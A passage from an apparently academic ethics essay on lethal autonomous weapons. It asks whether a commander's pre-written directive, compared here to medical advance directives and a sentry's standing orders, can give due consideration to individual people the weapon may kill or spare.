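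Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but that there is a wealth of evidence that they often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is hard to discuss all the possibilities beforehand. Devitt still sees some hope, because designers can limit what a machine does and a machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

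The comparison is also weak because a care directive has authority only as the patient's decision about her own body, and the man at the stream has signed no such directive. This difference may not matter much for Devitt's main concern, which is keeping commanders responsible. It matters more if the directive is supposed to give the man what others owe him. Patients also usually have a doctor or relative at the bedside who can see when the document doesn't fit the situation.

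### A class of people and one man

A commander who writes a directive can only describe the people it covers, because she doesn't know who will turn up. Her reason can still, in a legitimate sense, be about a particular person. Someone who fences her pond does so for the sake of any child who might wander in. If the fence stops a child, it would be strange to tell his parents that it wasn't put up for *him*. Similarly, people who fit mines with a timer that disables them after a month may be acting for the sake of farmers they will never meet.

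A reason adopted beforehand can explain why a weapon spared someone, but it is much less able to show that anyone considered the people the weapon killed as individuals. Suppose the directive says to spare anyone who is undressed and unarmed. The commander has then considered the bather, though only in a general way, but not a man in uniform who sits down by the water and weeps. If the weapon kills him, she can't say that she weighed his life and found the advantage greater, because she weighed the life of a typical enemy soldier.

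A directive may still spare more people than soldiers do. Suppose that 8 out of 100 lawful targets each have a different feature that would make a decent soldier hesitate, and the commander thinks of 5 of these features and directs her weapon to spare anyone who has them. The weapon spares 5 men, while soldiers who notice all 8 features but are moved only half the time spare 4 on average. But the weapon spares none of the 3 men whose features the commander didn't think of, and each of them would have had an even chance with the soldiers.

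Standing orders are about classes of people too, but they rely on the judgment of whoever carries them out. A sentry with orders to shoot anyone who crosses the wire may hold fire when a child crosses it chasing a ball, and the officer who wrote the order probably expected him to. That is partly why she could keep the order short. The same words would be a much harsher order if she gave them to a weapon, and to get the same result she would have to write down every exception she had trusted the sentry to make.

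A mine makes no exceptions. A weapon with a good directive can do much better, since it can distinguish a bather from a mortar crew. But while it is out of contact, it makes only the exceptions its instructions provide for. Tight limits on time and area may therefore protect people as well as a longer list of exceptions would. A commander can form a fairly realistic idea of who will be in one valley over the next hour, but not of who will be in a whole province over the next month.

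The two routes could work together. A more capable machine might recognise exceptions that the commander hadn't listed but would have wanted. Similarly, a secretary who knows that his employer hates parties can decline an invitation for her before she hears of it, acting on her reason even if he loves parties himself. Deference may prevent a machine from being a moral agent, on Gudmunsen's account, but it would be an advantage here because the weapon is supposed to act on the commander's reasons rather than its own.

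It would have to guess those reasons correctly, though. Bellaby warns that a learned system becomes less dependable the further it gets from familiar cases, while the people in charge remain just as responsible. A model whose choices change when someone rewords the same facts would be a poor secretary. Devitt's simulations could help test this before launch. The commander could see how often the weapon did what she would have wanted with people her directive doesn't mention, such as the weeping man.
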